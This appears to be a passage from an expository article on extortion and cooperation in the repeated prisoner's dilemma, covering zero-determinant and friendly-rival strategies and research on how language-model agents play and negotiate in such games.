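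Commitment is also easier to believe when giving in would have consequences elsewhere. Suppose a supplier sells to several manufacturers who can see its dealings with one another. The supplier gains 0.58 points a round by giving in to one extortioner. But if that leads even one other manufacturer to replace a fair deal with Extort-2, the supplier loses 0.75 points a round with that manufacturer and is worse off overall. A supplier with only one customer doesn't have this reason to hold out.

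A rule that its owner cannot quickly change is more convincing than one that adapts to every contract. A supplier could have its sales agent follow a fixed strategy for a year and let customers inspect that strategy before they set their own terms. Announcing the strategy without letting customers inspect it would be less convincing, because X has a reason to test whether the announcement is true. An extortioner can also commit in this way, so whoever commits first still has the advantage.

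## Strategies that never earn less than the partner and still cooperate

A generous defender makes extortion unprofitable but still earns less than the extortioner. Other strategies also ensure that no opponent can earn more than they do in the long run, yet two players who use them cooperate with each other. In their 2018 article on partners and rivals, Hilbe and colleagues found that most well-known strategies achieve only one of these two aims.

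### Partners and rivals

A partner strategy, such as the generous strategy (1, 1/8, 1, 1/4), earns R against a copy of itself. If an opponent's defections push the partner's payoff below R, the opponent also earns less than R. A rival strategy, such as always-defect or any extortionate strategy, never earns less than its opponent.

A partner strategy can still earn less than its opponent, as the generous strategy does against always defect. In a Harvard press release, *Study examines how 'partner and rival' strategies foster cooperation* (2018), one of the researchers accepts that the other side may sometimes get more than he does, but says it would get even more by cooperating fully. A rival strategy never earns less than its opponent, but two rivals earn only P from each other.

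A strategy that never earned less than its partner and still cooperated with its own copy would deny an extortioner its lead and earn the mutual cooperation payoff, R = 3, against that copy. Its opponents would also have a reason to cooperate. An opponent can't average more than the strategy does, and the two averages can't add up to more than 2R, so the opponent can't average more than R.

Hilbe and colleagues point out that no strategy can be both a partner and a rival if the expected number of rounds is finite. A partner must never defect first, while a rival must never cooperate first, because the game might end before the rival could get even. Without discounting, a loss in a single round does not affect the long-run average, so TFT is both a partner and a rival as long as nobody makes a mistake.

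### One mistake between two tit-for-tat players

Suppose two TFT players are cooperating and A defects by accident. In the next round, B copies the defection while A copies B's earlier cooperation. They keep taking turns defecting until another mistake interrupts the pattern, and each earns an average of half a point less per round than if both cooperated.

B could stop this by forgiving the first defection, but a player who always forgives is easy to exploit. *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* (Murase and Baek, 2020) describes this as the central difficulty. A player must forgive an accidental defection to be a partner and punish a deliberate one to be a rival, without knowing which it has just seen.

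### Searching for losing cycles

Murase and Baek call a strategy that manages both a friendly rival. It has to meet two requirements:

- Two copies cooperate in almost every round as mistakes become very rare.
- No opponent earns more than the strategy does in the long run, whatever rule the opponent uses.

The second requirement covers infinitely many opponents, but a finite check is enough. If Y remembers two rounds, there are 16 possible joint histories of both players' last two moves. Y's rule determines Y's next move after each history, and X can cooperate or defect, so arrows lead from each history to two possible next ones. Each closed loop of arrows has a total, which is the number of rounds in which Y defects alone minus the number in which Y cooperates alone. If some loop has a negative total, X can repeat it forever and pull further ahead each time. If none does, X cannot keep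 pulling ahead, because any long game consists of such loops plus a few leftover rounds.

Yi, Baek and Choi (2016), in *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat*, used an earlier version of this test and showed that tit-for-two-tats fails it. Tit-for-two-tats defects only after its opponent defects twice in a row. Against WSLS, it can get stuck in a four-round loop in which it plays C, C, D, D while WSLS plays D, D, D, C. In each loop, it cooperates alone twice and defects alone once, so it falls another 5 points behind.

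No memory-one strategy can both guarantee that it never earns less than its partner and reliably restore cooperation after a mistake. A deterministic strategy must defect after being exploited and after mutual defection, or a player who always defects would earn more. To sustain cooperation, it must also cooperate after mutual cooperation. Only GRIM and TFT meet all three conditions, and neither reliably restores cooperation after a mistake.

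Of the 65,536 deterministic strategies with two rounds of memory, 8 are friendly rivals. Murase and Baek used a supercomputer to search the 18 billion billion with three rounds of memory and found about 7 trillion friendly rivals.

### TFT-ATFT and CAPRI

In Yi and colleagues' strategy, TFT-ATFT, the player who makes a mistake is the one who repairs it. The player normally uses TFT, but after its own mistake it switches to anti-tit-for-tat, playing the opposite of the opponent's last move. It returns to TFT once both sides cooperate again, or if the opponent defects twice in a row while the player cooperates. The player needs two rounds of memory to notice its own mistake, because it must compare its last move with the one TFT required.

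CAPRI, Murase and Baek's preferred friendly rival, bases each move on the previous three rounds. Its name comes from its five rules: cooperate after mutual cooperation, accept punishment after defecting by mistake, punish a partner's defection by defecting once, recover cooperation if either side cooperates after mutual defection, and in all other cases defect.

The table shows what happens when A defects by mistake and both players use the same strategy. A's move comes first.

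| Round | TFT | TFT-ATFT | CAPRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (A's mistake) | DC | DC | DC |
| 2 | CD | DD | CD |
| 3 | DC | CD | CC |
| 4 | CD | CC | CC |
| Cost to each player | half a point a round until the next mistake | 3 points | 1 point |

In TFT-ATFT's second round, A defects because B has just cooperated and A does the opposite of B's last move. B, still playing TFT, defects in retaliation. A then responds to B's defection by cooperating, while B copies A's second defection. Each has now defected twice, and B will next copy A's cooperation.

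An opponent can't exploit CAPRI's repair, because only the player's own mistake can start it. The repair is as short as a friendly rival's can be, since B has to retaliate at least once to avoid exploitation.

### The reply to an extortioner

If TFT-ATFT makes no mistakes, it plays exactly like TFT against Extort-2, so both end up defecting. A friendly rival never averages less than its opponent, and Extort-2 always gets twice its partner's surplus, so under the usual payoffs neither earns any surplus when they play each other.

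A friendly rival therefore refuses extortion completely. It earns 1 point a round during the standoff, compared with 1.67 for the generous defender and 2.25 for a partner who gives in. The extortioner also earns 1, compared with 2.33 against the generous defender, so it has more reason to concede to a friendly rival. It loses no more by conceding than it would against TFT, because TFT-ATFT and CAPRI also return to cooperation after the extortioner cooperates once.

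### Payoffs and more than two players

The test for losing cycles counts one-sided defections, so it doesn't depend on the size of the payoffs. A ZD player has to calculate its probabilities from T, R, P and S, but a friendly rival can follow the same rule in any game where R > P, T > S and 2R > T + S. These games include the prisoner's dilemma, Snowdrift and the stag hunt, even though defecting on a cooperator in the stag hunt earns less than mutual cooperation. Murase and Baek add that a player can safely announce such a rule and should do so, because an opponent who knows it can do no better than adopt it too.

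Friendly rivals need more memory in larger groups. In a three-player game, the third player can't tell from a short record whether one of the others is correcting a mistake or attacking. Murase and Baek (2020), in *Friendly-rivalry solution to the iterated n-person public-goods game*, report that a friendly rival among n players must remember at least n rounds. Their generalization of CAPRI uses 2n − 1 rounds, or five for three players.

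### Cumulative reciprocity

*Evolution of cooperation through cumulative reciprocity* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) proposes a rule that takes the whole history of the game into account but requires tracking only one number. A player using it tracks d, the partner's defections so far minus its own, and cooperates as long as d is no greater than a fixed tolerance Δ.

The partner's lead in total payoff is always 5d, because both players earn the same after mutual cooperation or mutual defection, and each one-sided defection shifts the difference in total payoffs by 5 points in the defector's favor. Once d exceeds the tolerance, the partner can gain from another one-sided defection only after accepting one in return. Li and colleagues prove that the long-run average payoffs are therefore equal against any opponent, at any error rate.

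With a tolerance of 3, an exploiter can defect four times before the other player responds, which puts it 20 points ahead of that player. But it earns only 8 points more than it would have by cooperating, 2 for each defection, and it keeps all 8 only if the fourth defection comes in the last round. If the game continues, it has to cooperate alone once to restore cooperation, and it loses 3 points by doing so. It does better to stop after three defections, keep the 6 points and cooperate from then on.

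The count also prevents alternating retaliation. If A defects by mistake and B defects in return, the two are level again and A has no reason to retaliate. With a higher tolerance, many mistakes draw no retaliation at all. The last column of the table follows from Li and colleagues' formula for very rare errors, except for the zero-tolerance value, which comes from tracing the moves.

| Tolerance Δ | Defections before a response | Partner's largest lead | Lead per round over 20 rounds | Mistakes between copies that draw a defection |
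|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5 | 0.25 | All |
| 1 | 2 | 10 | 0.5 | 1 in 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 20 | 1 | 1 in 7 |
| 10 | 11 | 55 | 2.75 | 1 in 21 |

More tolerance barely increases cooperation between two cumulative reciprocators. If 5 per cent of moves go wrong, they cooperate in 93.5 per cent of rounds with a tolerance of 1 and 94.3 per cent with a tolerance of 3, and no strategy can exceed 95 per cent. The disadvantage against Extort-2 is larger. With a tolerance of 3, mutual defection begins after about 25 rounds instead of TFT's 13, and the extortioner finishes 20 points ahead instead of 5.

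### Honest partners who use other rules

Most of these guarantees of cooperation cover a strategy playing against a copy of itself, but a negotiator's honest partners may follow different rules. The next table gives long-run average payoffs when both sides make very rare mistakes, calculated from each strategy's moves, with the left-hand strategy's payoff first.

| | Own copy | TFT | Always cooperate | Extort-2 |
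|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFT | 2.25, 2.25 | 2.25, 2.25 | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| TFT-ATFT | 3, 3 | 2.67, 2.67 | 3.67, 2 | 1, 1 |
| CAPRI | 3, 3 | 2, 2 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Cumulative reciprocity | 3, 3 | 2.25, 2.25 | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| Generous ZD, factor 2 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 1.67, 2.33 |

With a TFT partner, TFT-ATFT repairs its own mistakes but not the partner's, after which the two players take turns defecting. CAPRI punishes the partner's mistake once, but TFT retaliates, which CAPRI's rules don't allow for, and both players end up defecting every round. Cumulative reciprocity only delays the alternating defections. With a tolerance of 3, it overlooks three of the partner's mistakes, but the fourth starts the alternation. If the partner sometimes forgives, as generous TFT does, the alternation ends and cumulative reciprocity returns to full cooperation.

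The results with a partner who always cooperates are worse. After its own mistake, TFT-ATFT keeps defecting against such a partner until another mistake occurs, which leaves the partner with 2 points a round, less than the 2.25 it would get from Extort-2. CAPRI stops exploiting the partner only after two mistakes close together, so the partner gets almost nothing as mistakes become rare.

Yi and colleagues, and later Murase and Baek, added a third requirement, that the strategy earn more than an unconditional cooperator. Otherwise unconditional cooperators could spread through a population by chance, and defectors could then invade.

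A single negotiating agent can do without this requirement, and about 2.8 trillion of the 7 trillion friendly rivals with three-round memory don't meet it. TFT-ATFT could drop it by cooperating after two rounds in which it defected and the partner cooperated. A mistaken defection against an unconditional cooperator would then start a run of two defections instead of a long series. The strategy would remain a friendly rival, because an opponent can't force that history and two copies never pass through it when they recover from a mistake.

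### Tests in evolving populations

Yi and colleagues added TFT-ATFT to the 16 deterministic memory-one strategies in a large simulated population with 1 per cent errors. It took over almost the whole population from 99.3 per cent of 4,854 starting mixtures. Murase and Baek prove that no mutant is more likely to replace a friendly rival than it would be by chance alone, whatever the population size or the strength of selection. A generous ZD strategy is guaranteed this protection only if its factor is low enough for the population size.

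A strategy that is hard to replace can still be unlikely to appear. In *Grouping promotes both partnership and rivalry with long memory in direct reciprocity*, Murase and Baek (2023) let populations draw on every deterministic strategy with up to three rounds of memory. When everyone played everyone else, friendly rivals made up about a thousandth of the population. Being just a partner or just a rival was usually good enough, and other cooperative strategies that earned the same could displace friendly rivals by chance.

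Dividing the population into 1,000 pairs changed the outcome. Players met only their own partner but sometimes copied successful players from other pairs. A strategy then had to avoid losing within its pair and earn enough for players in other pairs to copy it. As long as new strategies appeared often enough, friendly rivals became the most common type, and cooperation approached 100 per cent even when its benefit was only 1.5 times its cost.

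Li and colleagues tested cumulative reciprocity with a tolerance of 1. Starting from 0.1 per cent of the population, it invaded six of nine resident strategies, including an extortionate strategy with an extortion factor of 2, at error rates of 1, 5 and 10 per cent. It could not invade unconditional cooperators, who do slightly better because they never retaliate after a mistake. Against win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS), it needed a starting share of 37 to 49 per cent, depending on the error rate.

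When cumulative reciprocity competed with 14,641 memory-one strategies under the usual payoffs, most of the population ended up using it. But when R, the reward for mutual cooperation, rose from 3 to about 3.6, strategies like generous tit-for-tat took over, and at slightly higher values win-stay, lose-shift did. Cumulative reciprocity therefore has its greatest advantage when that reward is modest.

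*Evolutionary dynamics under coordinated reciprocity* (2025) proposes a related rule that counts how often the two players' moves have agreed and cooperates once the count passes a threshold. In simulations, this rule also sustained cooperation between its own variants and outperformed a range of strategies that remember one or two rounds.

### A test with people

Li and colleagues also asked whether people behave like cumulative reciprocators. They recruited 172 people online to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma in pairs for at least 20 rounds. In half the pairs, the computer reversed 10 per cent of moves. Players learned when this happened to their own move but not when it happened to the other player's. They cooperated in 73 per cent of rounds without errors and 63 per cent with them.

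The researchers then compared each person's 20 decisions with those that eight strategies would have made, including TFT, WSLS, TFT-ATFT, CAPRI and cumulative reciprocity with a tolerance of 3. All eight predicted the decisions equally well when there were no errors, but when there were errors, only cumulative reciprocity predicted all 20 decisions for a substantial number of people.

The design may have favoured this result, because the screen showed in every round how often each player had cooperated so far. A cumulative reciprocator needs this information, and people in real negotiations may not keep such a careful count. The experiment shows that the rule resembles how some people respond to mistakes, but it included no extortioner, so it didn't test whether people who use the rule can make one concede.

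### When equal treatment is not enough

These strategies ensure equal payoffs but not high ones. Against an extortioner who never changes strategy, both sides get 1 point a round for as long as the relationship lasts.

Equality also depends on both sides having the same payoffs. When the payoffs differ, an equal number of one-sided defections can bring unequal gains. Suppose late payment is worth 7 to the manufacturer instead of 5, while the supplier's payoffs stay the same. If the two take turns exploiting each other, the manufacturer averages 3.5 and the supplier 2.5. The manufacturer prefers this to steady cooperation, which would give each side 3. A supplier who uses TFT-ATFT or cumulative reciprocity would accept the alternation indefinitely, because the defections balance.

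Finally, both players need an accurate record of the moves. Yi and colleagues expect TFT-ATFT to withstand misread moves only if they are much rarer than moves made by mistake. Cumulative reciprocity is vulnerable in a different way, because past misreadings stay in its count. Suppose two players have a tolerance of 3 and one of them sometimes mistakes cooperation for defection. Each misreading raises that player's count without lowering the other's. After eight misreadings, both counts can be above 3 at once, so both players defect even though neither tried to gain an advantage. Only misreadings in the opposite direction can bring the counts back down. A manufacturer and a supplier could avoid this by keeping a shared log of deliveries and payments and settling any disagreement about an entry before it affects the next order.

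## How language-model agents play repeated games

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a language model produces each move from a prompt that describes the game and some of its history, not from a built-in strategy, and a small change in the wording can change the move. Researchers either ask a model for its move after each possible outcome of the previous round, which yields a memory-one strategy, or let it play whole matches. The first method ignores anything a model might learn from a longer history, but its results can be used directly in the payoff calculations.

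### Strategies elicited from five models

Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, described the game without naming it. They called the moves L and R, gave the usual payoffs, said the interaction would last "several rounds" and reported only the previous round's outcome. They then asked each model 50 times for an opening move, and 50 times for its next move after each of the four possible outcomes.

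| Model | Opens with cooperation | Cooperates after CC, CD, DC, DD | Closest known strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | (1, 0, 1, 1) | Forgiver |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82% | (1, 0, 0.02, 0.42) | Win-stay, lose-shift |
| GPT-4o | 100% | (1, 0, 0, 0) | GRIM |
| GPT-5 | 100% | (1, 0, 0.54, 1) | Between win-stay, lose-shift and Forgiver |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | (1, 0.26, 0.98, 0.56) | Generous TFT |

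All five models continued mutual cooperation every time, and four always retaliated after the partner exploited them. They differed mainly in how they restored cooperation. Claude played Forgiver, which defects only in the round after the partner has exploited it.

In an endless game, all five are partner strategies by Pal and colleagues' definition, which allows an opponent to earn as much by defecting as by cooperating, but not more. If the game has a 1 per cent chance of ending after each round, only the GPT-4o and Llama strategies remain equilibria. Claude's rule does not, because it retaliates once and then cooperates again, so an opponent who always defects earns 5 and 1 in alternate rounds. In an endless game, the defector averages exactly 3, the same as a cooperator, while Claude's rule averages 0.5. When the game can end, the early 5 counts for slightly more and the defector's average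 rises to 3.01. GPT-5's rule has the same weakness.

### What these rules would earn against Extort-2

Nobody has reported playing these matches. The figures in this part are arithmetic from the elicited probabilities, not experimental results.

Suppose Extort-2 is X and Claude's rule is Y, with X's move first. After CC, the next round is CC with probability 8/9 and DC with probability 1/9. After DC, Claude's rule retaliates, so the next round is CD with probability 1/3 and DD with probability 2/3. Claude's rule cooperates after both of these outcomes. After CD, X cooperates half the time, so the next round is CC or DC with equal probability. After DD, X always defects, so the next round is DC. The long-run shares of CC, CD, DC and DD are 9/21, 2/21, 6/21 and 4/21, and the averages are

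X: (9 × 3 + 6 × 5 + 4 × 1)/21 = 61/21 ≈ 2.90  
Y: (9 × 3 + 2 × 5 + 4 × 1)/21 = 41/21 ≈ 1.95

The next table gives the same calculation for all five models. Its last column pairs each rule with an honest partner who plays TFT, with very rare mistakes on both sides.

| Elicited rule | Extort-2 averages | Model's rule averages against Extort-2 | Model's rule averages with a TFT partner |
|---|---|---|---|
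| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.90 | 1.95 | 2.67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.87 | 1.94 | 3.00 |
| GPT-5 | 2.74 | 1.87 | 2.45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.85 | 1.43 | 1.94 |
| GPT-4o | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Extort-2 would do better by cooperating with any of these rules, since steady cooperation earns 3. But extorting Claude's rule loses it only a tenth of a point per round, versus two thirds of a point against the generous defender with a factor of 2. A greedier extortioner, with a factor of 10 and φ again at half its upper limit, loses even less, averaging 2.93 while Claude's rule averages 1.19. So Claude's rule is not unbending, and an extortioner that adjusts its demand would have little reason to lower it.

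GPT-4o's rule keeps an extortioner from gaining anything, but it treats honest partners the same way. One mistake by either side ends its cooperation with TFT, and both then earn 1. Llama's rule does best in the last column because it sometimes forgives a defection. Against Extort-2, it earns about 0.3 points a round less than it would by giving in, but it loses nothing with the honest partner.

Explaining the situation might make a GRIM-like model more forgiving. Pal and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Akata and colleagues in which GPT-4 did not cooperate again after a single defection unless it was told in the prompt that the other player could make mistakes.

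These calculations assume that a model would follow its elicited rule for thousands of rounds. In a real match it would usually see a longer record, and might notice that the other player kept defecting. When Pal and colleagues showed the models the last two rounds instead of one, Claude also defected after mutual cooperation if the other player had exploited it in the round before that. With this longer memory, the Claude, GPT-4o and GPT-5 strategies were still partners in a nearly endless game, but the Gemini and Llama strategies were not.

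### How one sentence changes the strategy

Pal and colleagues also added single sentences to the prompt and elicited the strategies again.

| Added sentence | Result |
|---|---|
| "Try to get more points than the other agent." | Claude, Gemini, GPT-4o and GPT-5 defect almost always. Llama plays GRIM. |
| "Maximize your own number of points." | Claude always defects, and Gemini and GPT-4o nearly always do. GPT-5 resembles win-stay, lose-shift, and Llama plays GRIM. |
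| "Think about fair outcomes." | All five cooperate except after being exploited, when only Gemini usually does. |
| "Accumulate many points, but do not exploit." | Claude and GPT-4o always cooperate. The others cooperate except, at least sometimes, after being exploited. |
| "Be a saint." | All except Llama always cooperate. |

The second row shows that the lesson of the computer tournaments is hard to apply to a prompt. Programs that researchers optimised for a high total score learned to cooperate with cooperators. Telling Claude Sonnet 4 to maximise its own points had the opposite effect, even though the original prompt already said that its final reward was its total points. An instruction in a prompt does not work like a training objective, so a designer has to test its effect.

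Kind instructions can also remove a model's resistance to extortion. Claude and GPT-4o become unconditional cooperators when the prompt tells them not to exploit, and Extort-2 can fully exploit an unconditional cooperator. Adding the sentence about fairness is safer for most of these models. Claude's rule then stays at (1, 0, 1, 1), and GPT-4o's changes from GRIM to a rule close to Claude's.

Even neutral information changed some strategies. After Pal and colleagues told the models that the game would end with probability 0.01 after each round, Llama switched from a forgiving rule to GRIM. By the same calculation as before, its long-run payoff against Extort-2 would fall from 1.94 to 1. Claude's rule stayed the same even when the probability of ending was 0.5, which makes retaliation a much weaker deterrent.

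### Matches against classical strategies

For *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Kenneth Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros ran seven evolutionary tournaments in which models played full matches. Most tournaments combined ten classical strategies with models from OpenAI and Google. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Claude 3 Haiku joined for the last tournament. Each model saw up to 20 previous rounds and gave a reason for its move. After each of five phases, higher-scoring strategies gained copies at the expense of the others.

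The models almost always survived, and their styles differed. Gemini exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against defectors. OpenAI's models cooperated more, which hurt their results badly when many opponents were hostile. Claude was the most likely to restore cooperation after either side had defected. In nearly 32,000 written explanations, the models often discussed how long the match might last and what strategy the opponent was using.

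None of the ten classical strategies was an extortioner. They included TFT, GRIM, win-stay-lose-shift, an alternator and a player that inferred its opponent's strategy. The matches were also too short for a good test of extortion. They lasted about ten rounds on average when the chance of ending after each round was 10 per cent, and about four when it was 25 per cent. To enforce an extortion factor of 2 exactly, a player needs a match with an expected length of at least 4.5 rounds.

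*Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani, 2025) used a much larger field of 240 strategies. Matches either lasted 50 rounds or had a 5 per cent chance of ending after each round, and each pair played 20 times. The researchers report that the models matched or outperformed the best classical strategies, cooperated readily with cooperative opponents and defected more against hostile ones.

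Singh and colleagues probably included some extortioners in their experiment, because several of the names they list match programs in the Axelrod library, which contains Extort-2. But they don't say whether Extort-2 took part, and they report no results against any extortioner. They also don't name the language models, so the experiment can't show whether a particular model resisted extortion.

They also tested how players responded when an opponent changed strategy partway through a match, as an extortioner might after building trust. According to their table, the best model took 3.7 rounds to recover after the switch, compared with 5.4 for ten human participants. But elsewhere the paper states that models adapt more slowly than people.

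The reported payoffs raise further doubts. Against opponents that never switched, the model reportedly cooperated in 81.4 per cent of rounds and averaged 4.25 points. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player who cooperates that often can average at most 3.37. Unless the payoffs use a different scale, at least one of these figures is wrong. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that a language model would detect a partner's turn to extortion.

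Models that play only each other may face little extortion. Claude's rule came first in 12 of Pal and colleagues' 15 tournaments among the elicited rules, but it mostly met other cooperative strategies. When the models played actual matches of "at least" ten rounds, every pair cooperated throughout. When the prompt said there would be exactly ten, only GPT-5 ever defected, and only in the last round.

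### Newer models

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models on 38 games, including several versions of the prisoner's dilemma, and found large differences between them. The models saw the complete history and knew how many rounds they would play, usually ten. The table shows how often the models cooperated, depending on the other side's last move, pooled across games in which players could cooperate.

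| Model | After cooperation | After defection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.8% | 0.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Claude Opus 4.6 played much like TFT. In an endless game against Extort-2, a player with exactly its response rates to the last move would average about 1.2, close to the result of complete refusal. This is again a calculation, not a match Affonso ran. GPT-5 Nano would also give an extortioner almost nothing, but only because it defects against everyone. A test that measured only the extortioner's payoff would rate the two models as similarly resistant, although only Claude Opus 4.6 cooperates with honest partners.

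Llama 3.3 70B behaved differently in the two studies. In Pal and colleagues' study, it always cooperated after mutual cooperation, but in Affonso's, it cooperated less often after cooperation than after defection. Affonso used more random sampling, longer histories, a known final round and more kinds of game, and any of these could explain the difference. A model's strategy in one experiment therefore does not reliably predict how it will bargain in another.

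Knowing which round was last also gave some models a reason to defect. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time in each of the first nine rounds but never in the tenth, while Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 57 per cent of final rounds. Affonso suggests that Claude values cooperation in itself, but allows that it may not reason backward from the end of the game.

Affonso used 13 fixed opponents in the prisoner's dilemma. The paper names eight of them, including TFT, GRIM, always defect and win-stay-lose-shift, and none of the eight is an extortioner. The most capable models played each combination of game and opponent only once, so the estimates for individual models are imprecise.

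Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) asked models to write complete strategies in words, then turned these into programs. GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Gemini models (3.1 Pro and 2.5 Flash) each wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for each style of prompt. The programs played matches of 1,000 rounds, long enough for an extortioner to establish its ratio. The table shows what each model's aggressive and cooperative strategies earned on average against each other. A revised strategy is one that the model criticised and rewrote.

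| Model and version | Aggressive strategies | Cooperative strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, first version | 1.89 | 1.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, revised | 2.82 | 2.77 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, first version | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, revised | 2.29 | 1.47 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, first version | 2.40 | 2.40 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, revised | 1.43 | 1.34 |

Most of the aggressive strategies gained little or no lead. The clearest exception is Gemini 2.5 Flash after revision, whose aggressive strategies took about 2.7 times as much surplus as its cooperative ones. That figure is an average over many pairs of programs, so although it looks like extortion, it doesn't show that any program enforced a fixed ratio. In every case the aggressive strategies earned less than the 3 points available from steady cooperation.

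These results suggest that models can write cooperative strategies that make exploitation unprofitable, at least against aggressive strategies written by the same model. Errors weakened this protection. In simulated populations with equal numbers of each type, the first version of Claude's aggressive strategies took over in 2 per cent of runs without errors and 24 per cent when each move had a 10 per cent chance of going wrong.

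### Repetition compared with other ways to sustain cooperation

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared repeated play with three other ways to give self-interested agents a reason to cooperate, using four games that included the prisoner's dilemma. Under reputation, players change partners every round and see a record of each new partner's earlier behaviour. Under mediation, they can let a third party choose their move according to a public rule. Under contracts, they agree on payments that depend on what each player does. The players propose and vote on the mediators and contracts.

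The six entrants were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. All were instructed to maximise their own points. Tewolde and colleagues rescaled the payoffs so that 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates. The last column gives the result after a simulation in which better-scoring models replaced worse ones.

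| Mechanism | Average payoff | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 0.32 | not calculated |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records too | 0.23 | not calculated |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Repetition had a large effect even though the players saw only the last three rounds and the game had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round. An instruction to maximise points did not prevent cooperation, which qualifies Pal and colleagues' result on framing. However, the two studies used different models, and most of the models here could reason in writing before they moved.

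Reputation worked less well. The models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record at all. A good or bad record therefore may not discipline an extortioner. A supplier's complaint to other suppliers protects them only if their agents know how to use it, and the models often responded to extra information by cooperating less.

Contracts produced the highest total before selection but divided it very unequally. The version of Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56 and GPT-4o 0.45. Claude's figure varied widely between games, and Tewolde and colleagues describe it as sometimes too nice under contracts. A binding agreement can therefore prevent defection and still leave one side with most of the gain, as extortion can in the repeated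 game.

Tewolde and colleagues prove that each mechanism can support cooperation as an equilibrium, though repetition and reputation require some extra conditions. They note that bad equilibria are also possible. Their experiment paired models only with other models and included no player that tried to enforce an unequal share.

### No direct test of extortion

As of October 2026, no published experiment appears to report how a current language model responds to a fixed ZD extortioner. ShapeLLM is the closest language-model study, but its victim was a small model that kept training on the results of its games. Any claim that current models resist extortion, or give in to it, is therefore an inference from other experiments.

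Outside language models, *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* reports that agents that extorted naive learners became more cooperative when they also had to play against agents like themselves, and eventually cooperated with each other. Those agents adjusted a few probabilities through training, whereas a language model in use usually has fixed weights and can adapt only to what is in its prompt.

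Researchers could test this directly, with few new materials, by pairing a model with Extort-2 and, separately, with a TFT player who defects by mistake in 5 per cent of moves. Against Extort-2, a model that gives in would average about 2.25 points per round, and one that refuses completely would average about 1. The second match would show whether a model that refuses extortion also harms an honest partner who defects only by mistake. A third opponent could start as an extortioner and lower its demand after sustained refusal, to test whether a model that correctly refuses extortion will then accept a fair offer.

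### What changes when agents negotiate in words

In Pal and colleagues' experiment, a model could answer with only one letter, so it could not ask why the partner had defected, propose a different split or warn that it would stop cooperating. Real agents can do all of these things, so they may need fewer rounds to tell an error from a strategy. A supplier's agent that sees a third late payment can ask for an explanation immediately instead of waiting for more evidence.

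The extortioner can use words too. It can blame the late payments on a bank, claim that its terms are standard or insist that it has no authority to change them. The last claim is especially useful because it lets X assert, truthfully or not, that it is committed, which Y would have to infer from X's moves in the matrix game.

Negotiators can also manipulate more than their rate of cooperation. In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues say that human negotiators adjust their opening offers, the pace of their concessions and their flexibility to exploit differences in power and informal cues. They compare people with four language models, both when the players exchange only numbers and when they negotiate in ordinary language. They measure the timing and stiffness of concessions, neither of which exists when the only moves are to cooperate and defect.

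The evidence that models can be exploited is more direct in these richer settings. *Are LLM Agents Exploitable Negotiators?*, a workshop paper from the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, placed model negotiators in auctions, markets and public goods games with calculable equilibria. It compared the models' results with those equilibria and tested the models against rational and adversarial opponents. The models conceded too much, and an opponent could influence them with an extreme first offer or pressure. The models also often reached inefficient outcomes, even in simple games.

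Conceding after an extreme first offer is a different weakness from accepting a ZD strategy, because it can happen within a single deal, while Extort-2 gets its share by responding to the partner over many rounds. But a model that concedes under pressure would be unlikely to keep refusing extortion for long. The researchers recommend training models against adversaries and against themselves, although training against exploiters could also make them suspicious of honest partners.

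Understanding the other side does not guarantee a better deal. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) gave model agents information about what their negotiating partners wanted. The agents represented those preferences accurately early in their written reasoning, but this did not reliably improve their own results. By analogy, a model might correctly describe a partner's demands as extortionate and still accept them.

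*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compared 216 people with several leading language models and with Bayesian agents built for the task, using the same bargaining games. People and language models earned similar totals within their own groups, though they traded differently. The Bayesian agents earned the most by making aggressive proposals, even though other players often rejected them. An aggressive bargainer can tolerate many refusals when it loses little from each one and can make another offer, but an extortioner in the repeated prisoner's dilemma loses surplus in every round that its partner refuses to cooperate.
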